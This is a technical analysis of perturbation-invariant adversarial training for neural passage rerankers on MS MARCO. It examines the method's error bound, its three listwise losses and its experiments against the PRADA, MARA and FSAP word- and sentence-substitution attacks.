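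The most informative experiment is therefore to narrow the perturbation set in two separate ways. Allowing fewer substitutions weakens the attacker and should reduce the loss of clean accuracy under almost any of the explanations. Allowing just as many substitutions, but only those that human judges accept as harmless for the given query, mainly removes wrong labels. If clean MRR recovered as much with the human filter as with fewer substitutions, mislabelled changes would be the likely cause. If it recovered only with fewer substitutions, the fragile cues or the shortage of data would be more likely causes, and one could distinguish between them by adding training queries and checking whether the gap closes.

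## Perturbation-invariant adversarial training: the error bound and the three losses

Liu and colleagues train a reranker on two losses. The first is the ordinary ranking loss on unaltered passages. The second measures how much the model's ranking of a candidate list changes when an attacker alters some of the passages. They justify the second loss with a theorem, a ranking version of the error bound behind TRADES. The theorem is true, but their proof contains a false step, and their claim that the bound is tight is wrong as stated. Both errors are easy to fix.

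### Errors in a ranked list

Let $\pi_f(q,d)$ be the rank that model $f$ gives document $d$ for query $q$, and $\pi_y(q,d)$ the correct rank, with rank 1 at the top. The natural ranking error is the share of candidates that are not exactly where they belong:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{I}\{\pi_f(q,d)\neq\pi_y(q,d)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the candidate list, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The measure is harsh. If a model puts the document that should be last of 100 in first place and orders the other 99 correctly, every document is in the wrong place and the error is 100%.

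A classifier has a decision boundary where its predicted label changes. A ranking has no such line, so Liu and colleagues give each document a boundary of its own, one place above its correct rank: $\pi_n(q,d)=\pi_y(q,d)-1$. The top document can't go any higher, so its boundary is rank 2 instead. A document is near its boundary if the perturbation set $\mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)$ contains some version $d'$ for which

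$$[\pi_f(q,d)-\pi_n(q,d)]\cdot[\pi_f(q,d')-\pi_n(q,d)]\le 0$$

The product is negative if the original and the altered version are on opposite sides of the boundary, and zero if either is exactly on it. The boundary ranking error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of documents that are near their boundary and ranked correctly by the model when there is no attack. The robust ranking error is defined as the natural ranking error plus the boundary ranking error. For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues instead defined robust error separately and then derived the sum.

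Suppose the correct order of five documents is A, B, C, D, E and the model returns A, C, B, D, E. B and C are out of place, so the natural error is 2/5. Suppose also that an attack that substitutes synonyms can move D from fourth place to second but can't change the rank of A or E. D's boundary is rank 3, so the attack moves D across it, and the boundary error is 1/5. The robust error is the sum of the two, 3/5.

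The boundary error only counts documents that the model ranks in exactly the right place, so it cannot exceed $1-\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$. If a model misplaces 95 of 100 documents, its boundary error is at most 5%, even if an attacker can move every document.

### A bound without labels

Theorem 1 of the paper puts a limit on the boundary error:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{d\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \max_{d'\in\mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)}\ \mathbb{I}\{\pi_f(q,d)\neq\pi_f(q,d')\}$$

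The right-hand side is the share of documents whose rank an allowed change can alter. It is zero for a perturbation-invariant model. In the five-document example, suppose synonyms could also lift C from second place to first, while B can't move. The right-hand side is then 2/5, for C and D. C doesn't count on the left-hand side because the model had already misplaced it.

The correct rank $\pi_y$ appears only on the left-hand side. The right-hand side compares two rankings by the same model, so anyone can estimate it for any query and any set of candidates. This is useful on MS MARCO, where nobody knows the correct order of 100 candidates. According to *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021), the training data include no negative labels.

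Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) used the same property for image classifiers in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* They split the loss under attack much as TRADES does, and noted that the second part, which they call the smoothness loss, doesn't depend on labels. On CIFAR-10, training on 4,000 labelled images gave 32.5% accuracy under attack. Adding unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% reached when the added images were also labelled.

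### Checking the proof

The theorem follows because the boundary error only counts documents that start in their correct place. For a document whose correct rank is $r>1$, the boundary is $r-1$, so the first factor of the product is $r-(r-1)=1$. The product can be zero or negative only if the altered version ranks at $r-1$ or better, which is a change of rank. For the top document, the boundary is 2 and the first factor is $-1$, so the altered version must rank second or worse, which is also a change. Every document that counts on the left side therefore counts on the right side.

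Liu and colleagues argue differently in their appendix. They first drop the condition that the document starts in its correct place, which is legitimate because it can only increase the probability. Then they treat "the product is at most zero" as equivalent to "the two ranks differ". Ties aside, this would hold for two classes, since scores with opposite signs give different labels, but it is false for ranks. If the boundary is rank 2 and an attack moves a document from rank 5 to rank 4, the ranks differ but the product is $3\times2=6$.

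The equivalence also fails in the other direction, which is a more serious problem. A document that the model places exactly on its boundary, one rank too high, has a product of zero even if no synonym can move it. It counts in the intermediate quantity but not in the final bound, so replacing the equals sign with "at most" would not make the step valid. The condition dropped at the start would have excluded such documents.

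### Is the bound tight?

A bound is a poor training target if it can stay high while the error it limits is zero. Liu and colleagues argue that the gap between the bound and the error never exceeds the natural ranking error, and that ordinary training therefore shrinks it. Their argument relies on the same false equivalence, and here the conclusion is false too.

Suppose three documents are in the correct order, with scores of 3, 2 and 1, and synonyms can change only the second document's score, to anything between 0.5 and 2.5. That document can fall to third place but can't reach first. The natural error is zero, and so is the boundary error, because no document can rise above its correct rank. But one document in three can change rank, so the bound is 1/3. The bound therefore exceeds the sum of the two errors by 1/3, whereas the claim would allow no gap between them.

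Counting only promotions on the right-hand side fixes this, except that the top document can't rise, so its demotions are counted instead. The two sides then count the same correctly ranked documents and can differ only over documents that the model had already misplaced, so the gap is at most $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, as claimed. This change also suits the method, because the training attack searches for the highest-scoring version of each document, and raising one document's score while the others stay fixed never lowers its rank.

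Even so, the guarantee is weak, since it allows a gap of 0.95 if 95 of 100 documents are out of their exact place. The argument also requires that minimising the ordinary ranking loss moves the natural ranking error towards its minimum. In support, Liu and colleagues cite, among others, *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* by Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, but that paper is mainly a negative result. It proves that for three common measures of ranking quality, getting a convex loss close to its minimum does not guarantee a near-optimal ranking. The loss used here, like most ranking losses, is convex in the scores.

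Their example for average precision, one of the three measures, has three documents. With probability 8/13, documents 1 and 2 are relevant, and otherwise only document 3 is. Ranking document 3 first or last gives the same expected average precision, 0.74, and ranking it in the middle gives 0.71. A convex loss can't represent this preference. If two sets of scores bring the loss close to its minimum, so does every weighted average of them. As the average shifts from scores that rank document 3 last to scores that rank it first, document 3 has to pass or tie with the others.

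Natural ranking error isn't one of the three measures, so this neither refutes nor supports Liu and colleagues. A simpler problem on MS MARCO is that the ordinary loss only requires the labelled passage to score well above the rest. The loss can be close to zero with the other 99 candidates in any order, so the natural ranking error can still be 99%.

The right-hand side is still reasonable to minimise. It is arguably a better measure of robustness than the boundary error, because it also counts documents that the model has misplaced. A user who sees spam at the top of the results doesn't care whether it was previously at its correct rank or three places below it.

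### From the bound to a loss

The training loss of PIAT is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}$, is the pairwise loss on labelled, unaltered passages. To compute the second part, Liu and colleagues pick ten of a training query's candidates, excluding the labelled passage. They attack these with PRADA, replacing at most 20 words in each, and put the altered versions back among the untouched candidates. The model scores the original list $\mathcal{D}$ and the attacked list $\mathcal{D}_{adv}$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ measures how much the two results differ. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to accuracy on clean text.

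The loss differs from the theorem, which alters one document at a time and covers only whether that document moves. It compares whole lists containing several altered documents, so it also changes when an unaltered passage loses its place to an altered one, which is the damage users notice.

The paper's general formula for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ has a minus sign in front of the difference between the rankings, so minimising it would drive the rankings apart. This must be a slip, because minimising any of the three concrete versions brings the rankings closer together.

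**KL divergence.** The first version turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If $s_j$ is the score of document $j$ in the original list and $s'_j$ its score in the attacked list, then

$$p_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad p'_j=\frac{e^{s'_j}}{\sum_k e^{s'_k}},\qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{KL}}_{\text{adv}}=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{p'_j}$$

The loss is zero if all the shares are the same before and after the attack.

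**ListNet.** The other two versions use the probability of a complete order $\pi$. Imagine filling the ranks from the top by drawing documents at random, each with a probability equal to its share among the documents that are left:

$$P(\pi\mid s)=\prod_{j=1}^{N}\frac{e^{s_{\pi(j)}}}{\sum_{k=j}^{N}e^{s_{\pi(k)}}}$$

Here $\pi(j)$ is the document at rank $j$, and $N$ is the number of documents. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) introduced ListNet in *Learning to Rank*, where they argued that a ranking model should learn from whole lists instead of pairs. ListNet compares two probability distributions over orders, normally one from the model and one from the correct ranking. Liu and colleagues replace the correct ranking with the model's own scores before the attack:

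$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{ListNet}}_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{\pi}P(\pi\mid s')\log\frac{P(\pi\mid s')}{P(\pi\mid s)}$$

The paper's notation includes only the order of the clean list, but a KL divergence has to sum over all possible orders, so the formula here does. A list of 100 candidates has about $10^{158}$ orders, too many to compute the full sum. ListNet usually uses only each candidate's probability of ranking first, and with that shortcut this loss would be the KL loss with its two distributions swapped.

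**ListMLE.** Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, avoided the sum by using only the probability of the correct order. In PIAT, the order of the clean list, $\pi_s$, takes its place:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{ListMLE}}_{\text{adv}}=-\log P(\pi_s\mid s')$$

### A worked example

Suppose three passages have clean scores of 2, 1 and 0, and an attacker raises the third passage's score from 0 to 3. That passage moves from last place to first, and the other two each drop one place. The passages' shares change from 67%, 24% and 9% to 24%, 9% and 67%.

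For the KL loss, the logarithms of the ratios $p_j/p'_j$ are 1, 1 and $-2$. Weighting them by the clean shares gives $0.67+0.24-0.18=0.73$.

The ListMLE loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the original order. Before the attack, the first passage has a 67% chance of coming first, and the second has a 73% chance of beating the third for second place. The product of these chances is 0.486, so the loss is 0.72. After the attack, the chances are 24% and 12%. Their product falls to 0.029, and the loss rises to 3.53.

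| Loss | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0 | 0.73 |
| ListNet, all six orders | 0 | 1.29 |
| ListMLE | 0.72 | 3.53 |

Xia and colleagues give ListNet's loss with the target distribution first, the reverse of the order in PIAT. That version would be 1.60 here.

### Why use whole lists?

Liu and colleagues describe this kind of attack, in which one document climbs from the bottom to the top and the rest drop one place. They argue that users would notice it at once, but that the KL loss may not penalise it enough because the distribution as a whole changes little. The example only partly supports this. The promoted passage's share rose from 9% to 67%, which is a large change. But the KL loss weights each passage by its clean share, so the promoted passage has the smallest weight, and its own term is negative.

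The losses differ more clearly in how strongly they push the altered passage back down. The slope of the KL loss with respect to that passage's score is $p'_j-p_j$, which is 0.58 in the example and always less than 1. The slope of ListMLE is 1.55. ListMLE adds a separate penalty for each passage that used to rank above the altered one, so its slope can approach 99 for a passage that started at rank 100.

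ListMLE is also more closely tied to the theorem. Liu and colleagues call the right-hand side of their theorem a differentiable upper bound, but ranks change in jumps, so it has no useful gradient and training needs a loss in its place. If an attack reverses the order of any two passages, then at some rank the passage that belongs there has at most half of the remaining weight, and ListMLE is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. Dividing ListMLE by $\log 2$ therefore gives a smooth upper bound on the share of passages that this attack displaces. The KL loss has no such minimum, and would have been 0.07 if the attacker had raised the third passage only to 1.1, just above the second.

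The two losses also differ for a useless model that gives every passage the same score. Its KL loss is zero, and only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}$ stops training from drifting toward such a model. Its ListMLE loss would be $\log 6$, or 1.79, for three passages. However, ListMLE is never quite zero, even for a model that no attack can affect. It keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, and with clean scores of 4, 2 and 0 it would be 0.27 instead of 0.72. So it also trains the model to be more confident in its existing ranking. Xia and colleagues counted this as an advantage when the target was a correct ranking, but the advantage is less clear when the target is the model's own guess.

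Because the losses have very different scales, the same $\lambda$ doesn't give the same balance between the ordinary loss and the adversarial term. For 100 candidates with equal scores, ListMLE is 364, whereas the ordinary loss with one relevant passage and 99 others is 4.6. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for all three versions, so any difference between their results may be partly due to differences in the adversarial term's effective weight.

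### The model's own ranking as the target

Vanilla adversarial training keeps pushing altered passages down the ranking, however low they already are, whereas PIAT trains the model to rank each one where it ranked the original.

Suppose passage A has the relevance label and a score of 2, passage B also answers the query but has no label and scores 1, and passage C is irrelevant and scores 0. An attacker raises B's score to 3. The vanilla adversarial training loss keeps falling as B's score falls, even after B drops below C. With A and C fixed, the KL loss is smallest when the altered B scores exactly 1, and the ListMLE loss is smallest when it scores 1.06, so minimizing either one returns B to second place, its rank before the attack.

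Unlabelled answers like B are common. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to check MS MARCO's "hard" negatives, about 25 per query. GPT-4o-mini screened all the examples and GPT-4o rechecked the ones it flagged. The models found at least one relevant passage among the supposed negatives in 326,301 of 485,823 training examples (67%), although the paper's text gives the figure as up to 56%. Across all the datasets checked, 58% of the affected examples had only one such passage, so most individual negatives were still correct.

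These errors reduce accuracy on clean text. When Thakur and colleagues relabelled such passages as relevant in MS MARCO and several other training sets, the average nDCG@10 on BEIR rose from 0.508 to 0.515 for a small retriever and from 0.504 to 0.518 for a larger one. Vanilla adversarial training adds more examples with the same error. PIAT avoids this for the altered copies, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}$ still uses highly ranked unlabelled passages as negatives.

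When the target comes from the model, training can reduce the difference between two rankings by changing either of them. In the worked example, the KL loss falls if the altered passage's score drops from 3, but also if the clean version's score rises from 0, which would spoil the ranking that the loss is meant to protect. The slope is 0.58 for the altered score and 0.25 for the clean one, so the useful effect is stronger, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}$ counteracts the harmful one. Uesato and colleagues prevented the harmful change in their smoothness loss by holding the clean output fixed during each update. ListMLE does much the same without an extra step, because it uses only the order of the clean list, which a tiny change in a score normally doesn't affect.

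The target also moves during training. If the model gets worse at ranking clean text, the adversarial loss trains it to preserve the worse ranking under attack. Uesato and colleagues compared a moving target with a fixed one taken from a standard classifier, as in robust self-training. With plenty of unlabelled images, the fixed target gave clearly better accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and about the same on photographs of house numbers, and combining the two targets worked best. Some methods for making retrievers tolerate misspelled queries also use a consistency target, but they compute it from the correctly spelled query instead of the unaltered passage.

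## The first test of perturbation-invariant training on MS MARCO

Liu and colleagues tested PIAT on rerankers for the MS MARCO passages and presented the results at the AAAI conference in 2024. The PIAT models withstood PRADA better than models with any of the older defences, and they ranked unaltered passages slightly more accurately than undefended models did. But the experiment lacked some controls, so it is hard to tell how much of either gain comes from invariance.

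### How the experiment worked

BM25 picked 100 candidate passages for each query, and three neural models reranked them. ConvKNRM, the oldest and weakest, uses convolutional networks to match short phrases in the query with similar phrases in the passage. The other two were BERT and PROP, a variant of BERT with extra pre-training designed for search.

For the test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 development queries at random and, for each, used PRADA on nine passages spread evenly over ranks 11 to 100.

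For training, they attacked ten passages for each of 100,000 queries, producing a million altered passages. They describe 100,000 as a tenth of the training queries, but Wu and colleagues count half a million, so it is closer to a fifth. A tenth would be about right for all the questions in MS MARCO. Limiting the number of queries saved time, since PRADA has to check the target model's ranking after every trial swap. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022), which introduced CertDR, had left adversarial training out of its comparison because searching for attacks at each training step would be "prohibitively slow".

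Liu and colleagues compared PIAT, with $\lambda=0.5$, to CertDR, standard training, vanilla adversarial training and data augmentation. Data augmentation added two copies of each passage, with as many words replaced by random synonyms as PRADA replaced. It also differed from standard training in using the hinge loss.

### Better on clean and attacked lists

The table gives the results for BERT.

| Training | Clean MRR@10 | MRR@10 under attack | Attack success rate |
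|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
| Data augmentation | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2% |
| Vanilla adversarial | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| PIAT with KL | 0.3860 | 0.3686 | 41.2% |
| PIAT with ListMLE | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3% |
| PIAT with ListNet | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1% |

Both older defences gain robustness but lose clean accuracy. PIAT with ListMLE instead raises MRR by 0.0079 on clean lists and by 0.0480 on attacked ones. Vanilla adversarial training is worth using only if attacks are common enough, but by these numbers PIAT would be the better choice no matter how rare they are.

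The other two models showed the same pattern. With ListMLE, ConvKNRM's MRR rose from 0.2461 to 0.2534 on clean lists and from 0.1692 to 0.2018 under attack. PROP's rose from 0.3902 to 0.3992 and from 0.3352 to 0.3767. Without a defence, ConvKNRM lost 31% of its MRR under attack, compared with 16% for BERT and 14% for PROP. Vanilla adversarial training also reduced its clean accuracy more, by about 6% compared with 2% for the others. Still, the choice of model mattered more than the defence. An undefended BERT under attack (0.3225) ranked passages much better than the best-defended ConvKNRM did with no attack.

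Liu and colleagues marked an improvement as significant if it beat the best of the other methods at the 5% level. All of PIAT's improvements in MRR under attack and in attack success rate were significant. On clean lists, where standard training was the best of the other methods, the improvement with ListMLE was significant for all three models, the improvement with ListNet only for ConvKNRM, and the improvement with KL for none.

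These gains on clean lists are small. Over 1,000 queries, a gain of 0.0079 is about the same as moving the relevant passage from second place to first for 16 of them. Liu and colleagues don't mention repeating any training runs, and a significance test over queries doesn't account for chance differences between runs. But all three versions of PIAT beat standard training on clean lists for all three models. If the four runs for each model differed only by chance, the probability of standard training coming last all three times would be 1 in 64.

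(One number in the results must be a misprint. For ConvKNRM with ListNet, MRR under attack is 0.2035 for the top 10 but 0.2009 for the top 100. Counting more ranks can't lower the score.)

### Changing the weight of the two losses

Liu and colleagues also trained BERT with five values of $\lambda$, the weight of the ordinary loss, from 0.2 to 0.8. They plotted the results without giving the numbers, but reported that a very large $\lambda$ made the model much less robust while hardly improving its clean MRR. A very small $\lambda$ noticeably lowered clean MRR for little extra robustness. They found much the same for the other models.

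$\lambda$ looks like the trade-off parameter in TRADES, but the sweep over it doesn't quite fit the results for standard training. At $\lambda=1$, only the standard loss remains. In the sweep, clean MRR keeps rising slightly towards $\lambda=0.8$, and at 0.5 the ListMLE version is already 0.0079 above standard training. Clean MRR therefore has to drop by at least that much between 0.8 and 1.

This may be because giving the adversarial loss a small weight improves clean ranking, in which case the two goals conflict only beyond a certain point. Or PIAT and the standard baseline may differ in something other than $\lambda$, such as how long they trained. Running the PIAT code at $\lambda=0.95$ and $\lambda=1$ would probably show which explanation is right.

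### Where does the clean gain come from?

Liu and colleagues credit the large number of unlabelled passages that the adversarial loss can use. If that loss covers the full candidate lists, as its formula implies, each of the 100,000 queries contributes 100 original passages and ten altered ones. That makes 11 million query-passage pairs, each requiring a full pass through BERT. PIAT therefore used more data and more computation than standard training.

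Adding text alone doesn't seem to improve clean MRR, since data augmentation and vanilla adversarial training both added passages and both lowered it. But both methods trained on those passages with relevance labels, many of which are wrong, so their results don't show how the same passages would affect clean MRR under a loss without labels.

Of the three versions of PIAT, ListNet gave the most robust reranker for every model, by MRR@10 and attack success rate, while ListMLE gave the best clean MRR. If invariance were the main source of the clean gain, ListNet should lead on both. Some of the gain could come from ListMLE's tendency to make the model more confident in its own ranking. But the evidence is weak, since ListMLE's lead over ListNet is only 0.0018 for BERT.

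In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) show that training a reranker to give consistent scores can improve its ranking of unaltered text without making it harder to attack. Their reranker was built on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. A second language model paraphrased every training passage, and an extra loss penalised the squared difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The extra loss raised average nDCG@10 on unaltered text from 61.5 to 62.3 out of 100. But when an attacker swapped in words proposed by a language model, 94.5% of the attacked passages reached first place, compared with 93.8% without the extra loss. PIAT's gain on unaltered text may therefore have little to do with its resistance to PRADA.

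Three further training runs would help to separate the explanations:

- standard training with as much computation as PIAT;
- PIAT with random synonyms in place of PRADA's;
- PIAT with ListMLE on unaltered lists only.

If the last of these matched the clean MRR of 0.3910, the altered passages would not be what improved clean ranking.

Liu and colleagues examined invariance more directly for one query by plotting BERT's internal representations of its 100 candidate passages. After vanilla adversarial training, the altered passages were scattered and some had moved towards the relevant one, whereas after PIAT they stayed close to their originals. The PIAT loss trains for this effect, and a single query can't show how general it is.

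### The same attack in training and testing

PRADA produced the altered passages for both training and testing, so the results show how well PIAT resists an attack used in training. Liu and colleagues leave other and unseen attacks to future work.

PRADA is also a fairly weak search. It tries one synonym for each of at most 20 words, so it gets at most 20 new rankings per passage. Because it has access only to ranks, it discards any swap that raises the score without changing the rank, even if three such swaps together would have moved the passage up. An attacker with access to the scores would keep all three. A model can defeat PRADA if each single swap is slightly too weak to change the order.

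Tamber and colleagues gave their attacks a much larger search budget, with 256 altered versions per step and up to 512 steps. They warn that smaller budgets can make a defence look stronger than it is. But their attacks weren't limited to synonyms, so their success rates are weak evidence of how PIAT would do against a better synonym search.

### No attacks on the top ten

Wu and colleagues left out the top ten passages because these don't need promoting, and Liu and colleagues did the same. But a website owner gains a lot by moving from eighth place to first. These passages also have the closest scores to a relevant passage near the top, and often need only a small rise to overtake it. The loss of MRR under a realistic attack could therefore be larger for every model in the table, and the order of the defences might change.

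Attack success rates depend on the choice of ranks too. On the longer web documents, PRADA raised 84.5% of the documents it attacked between ranks 11 and 20, and 87.5% between ranks 91 and 100. Since the overall rate was 96.7%, the seven blocks in between must have averaged nearly 100%. *One Word is Enough* (2026), which describes attacks that change a document by a single word, also reports that documents in the middle of the list are the most vulnerable. Seven of the nine attacked passages per query come from this middle region, where a rise of a few places makes no difference to users, so MRR under attack is the better guide to harm.

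### Did each defended model face a new attack?

PRADA tailors each altered passage to one model, so a fair test would rerun the attack on every defended model. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they did this. They describe altering the nine passages and then giving the attacked list to the ranking models, which suggests that every model faced the same passages. However, they mention separately that BM25 faced passages built for BERT, which suggests that the neural models were attacked with passages built for them. Even if so, the attack may not have been rerun for each defence.

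Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, measured how much this matters for text classifiers. They trained BERT to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, then attacked it with TextFooler, another method that substitutes synonyms. Accuracy fell from 92% to 6%. They then trained the same model again on the same data, changing only the random seed. The new model had no defence, but it correctly classified 45% of the sentences altered to fool the first model. Running the attack again on the new model reduced its accuracy to 3%. For full-length reviews, the corresponding figures were 77% and 2%.

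A defence tested only on old attacks can look effective even if it does nothing. Si and colleagues found that training on altered sentences gave good results on old attacks but only 9% accuracy on new ones. They also had to email some researchers to ask which kind of test their papers had used.

With rerankers too, part of the drop from 92.1% could reflect a mismatch between the attack and the model. BM25 had no defence, yet only 56.4% of the passages built for BERT rose in its ranking, about the same as for BERT after vanilla adversarial training (55.1%). BM25 is a special case, though, because it ignores every word that isn't in the query.

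The doubt about whether Liu and colleagues reran the attack doesn't affect clean MRR. It also matters less for the comparison between PIAT and vanilla adversarial training, since both would have benefited from an outdated attack. PIAT's lead of 0.025 in MRR under attack over vanilla adversarial training is therefore better supported than its lead of 0.048 over standard training. One could check how much the doubt matters, using little compute, by retraining the undefended BERT with a new seed and testing it on the same altered passages. If about 90% of them still rose in the ranking, it would hardly matter whether the attack had been rerun, but if only 60% did, most of the apparent benefit of data augmentation and vanilla adversarial training could come from the way they were tested.

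## A 2026 retest with attacks written by language models, and neuron editing as a rival

The first test of PIAT used one attack, PRADA, for both training and testing. Two years later, in *Stop Hardening Everything*, the same research group (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PIAT against two newer attacks, one of which uses a language model to write the misleading text. PIAT was only a baseline in this paper, which mainly introduced a rival defence that edits 128 neurons of an already trained reranker. The group built each defence against one attack and then tested it on both.

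### The two attacks

The rerankers were monoBERT, which works like the one Nogueira and Cho built, and monoT5, whose language model has separate parts for reading and writing text. As in the first test, BM25 picked 100 candidates per query, and the attacker altered nine of those ranked 11 to 100. The test used 1,000 queries from MS MARCO and the queries from the TREC 2019 track.

The first attack, MARA, comes from *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024). It can replace words, phrases or whole sentences, and it uses PRADA for single words. A stand-in ranking model measures how much each edit helps, ChatGPT checks whether the text still reads naturally, and the attack learns by trial and error which edits help most per changed word. The 2026 paper calls MARA "gradient-based", which is only loosely true. Some of its parts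 use the stand-in's gradients, but it uses reinforcement learning to combine them.

The second attack, FSAP, comes from Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*. They gave a language model up to three misleading health documents and had it write a new one for a given query. On health questions from a 2021 TREC track, monoT5 ranked the average generated document above 97% of the accurate ones, even when the examples came from other queries.

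FSAP in this form adds new documents and doesn't alter existing ones. But the 2026 test measures how far an existing passage rises, and Liu and colleagues describe FSAP as making sentence-level changes, so they must have adapted it, though they don't explain how. They also needed examples of harmful text, but MS MARCO has no labels for it, which is why Bigdeli and colleagues had ruled out the dataset for their own experiments.

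### The clean cost depends on the training attack

The table gives MRR@10 on unaltered lists, multiplied by 100. "Vanilla" means vanilla adversarial training, and the second name in each heading is the attack used in training.

| Reranker and queries | Standard | Vanilla, MARA | Vanilla, FSAP | PIAT, MARA | PIAT, FSAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| monoBERT, MS MARCO | 38.3 | 37.5 | 36.1 | 38.6 | 38.0 |
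| monoT5, MS MARCO | 39.4 | 38.6 | 35.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| monoBERT, TREC 2019 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| monoT5, TREC 2019 | 85.1 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |

With MARA, as in the first test, vanilla adversarial training slightly reduces clean accuracy and PIAT does not reduce it. For monoBERT on MS MARCO, the scores are within 0.1 points of the 2024 BERT scores if we use the KL version of PIAT. With FSAP, vanilla adversarial training reduces clean accuracy two to five times as much as with MARA, and PIAT scores below standard training in every row.

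The largest drop, from 85.1 to 75.6, was measured on only 43 judged queries. The first relevant passage slipping from first place to second for eight of them would produce about the same drop. PIAT's drop from 85.1 to 83.2 corresponds to fewer than two such slips. The MS MARCO results are better evidence, because the drop from 39.4 to 35.3 corresponds to 82 slips in 1,000 queries. PIAT's changes on MS MARCO correspond to between 2 and 16 slips. Liu and colleagues report no significance tests or repeated training runs.

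Small differences in these scores may not be meaningful. CertDR trains on random synonyms and needs no attack, so its clean accuracy should be the same in both halves of the experiment. But for monoBERT on TREC 2019, it is 68.4 in the MARA half and 65.8 in the FSAP half, and it drops by 1.0 to 2.3 points in the other three rows. Either the researchers adapted CertDR to each attack or scores vary this much between runs. If scores do vary this much, PIAT's losses with FSAP could be due to chance, though the larger losses of vanilla adversarial training probably couldn't be.

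Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to overfitting, in which the model adapts too closely to one kind of attack. Another possible cause is that FSAP makes some irrelevant passages relevant. A synonym swap usually leaves an irrelevant passage irrelevant, but a language model that writes fluent text for a query may well produce something on topic. MS MARCO's labels mark relevance, not truth, so even a passage with a false answer can be relevant. Vanilla adversarial training would then push down text that matches the query. PIAT only holds the passage at its old rank, which is a milder error, and it did lose less clean accuracy. Human judges could test this explanation by grading a sample of the altered passages for relevance.

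This difference, whatever its cause, affects when the defence is worth using. For monoT5 on MS MARCO, vanilla adversarial training on MARA gives better average results than no defence if attacks affect more than about 30% of searches. With FSAP in both training and testing, the threshold is 68%. PIAT's threshold is 14% with FSAP. With MARA it has no threshold, because it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean searches.

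### Does protection carry over to another attack?

After PIAT's monoBERT was trained on MARA, 48.3% of MARA's passages rose on MS MARCO, compared with 59.1% of FSAP's. Part of this 10.8-point gap may only mean that FSAP is the stronger attack. It is fairer to compare results on FSAP alone, where 50.4% of passages rose when PIAT trained on FSAP instead of MARA. Training on a different attack from the one used in the test therefore appears to increase the share of passages that rise by 8.7 points.

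Even this comparison has a problem. An undefended model has trained on neither attack, so its scores under MARA and FSAP should each be the same in both halves of the experiment. The table gives the results for monoBERT on MS MARCO.

| Attack in the test | Defence built against | MRR, undefended | MRR, PIAT | Success rate, undefended | Success rate, PIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | MARA | 30.2 | 35.4 | 95.3% | 48.3% |
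| MARA | FSAP | 28.1 | 33.4 | 96.4% | 57.8% |
| FSAP | FSAP | 29.8 | 34.8 | 97.4% | 50.4% |
| FSAP | MARA | 28.5 | 33.8 | 98.5% | 59.1% |

The undefended model's MRR under MARA is 30.2 when the attack counts as "seen" and 28.1 when it counts as "unseen". Its MRR is lower in the unseen tests for both rerankers and both sets of queries, although the distinction means nothing for a model without a defence. Something else must have made those tests harder. Perhaps the researchers generated the unseen passages separately and the edits were stronger, but the paper gives no explanation.

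Comparing PIAT with the undefended model allows for this. PIAT's lead in MRR under attack is 5.2 and 5.0 points when it was trained on the test attack, and 5.3 points in both cases when it wasn't. Across all eight comparisons, including those with monoT5 and TREC 2019, PIAT loses no more MRR in the unseen test than the undefended model does. Document positions also shift more for both models in the unseen test. In the half with defences built against MARA, location square deviation rises from 13.5 to 24.2 for PIAT and from 36.5 to 46.2 for the undefended model.

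Only the success rate suggests that protection carries over poorly, and the undefended model is a poor baseline for that measure because its rate is already above 95% and can hardly rise. The results therefore don't show that PIAT overfits to its training attack. They are compatible with almost complete transfer between MARA and FSAP, which would not be very surprising because both can change whole sentences.

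Training against one attack can give no protection against a less similar one. Tamber and colleagues trained their reranker on HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens (words or parts of words) to swap. They then inserted unrelated sentences into relevant passages and counted every rise in score as a success. The success rate was 21.1% without a defence and 21.8% after HotFlip training. Training on inserted sentences reduced it to 0.2% but didn't help against swaps. When the attacker swapped in words proposed by a language model, 95.9% of the passages reached first place with the reranker trained on inserted sentences, compared with 93.8% with the undefended one.

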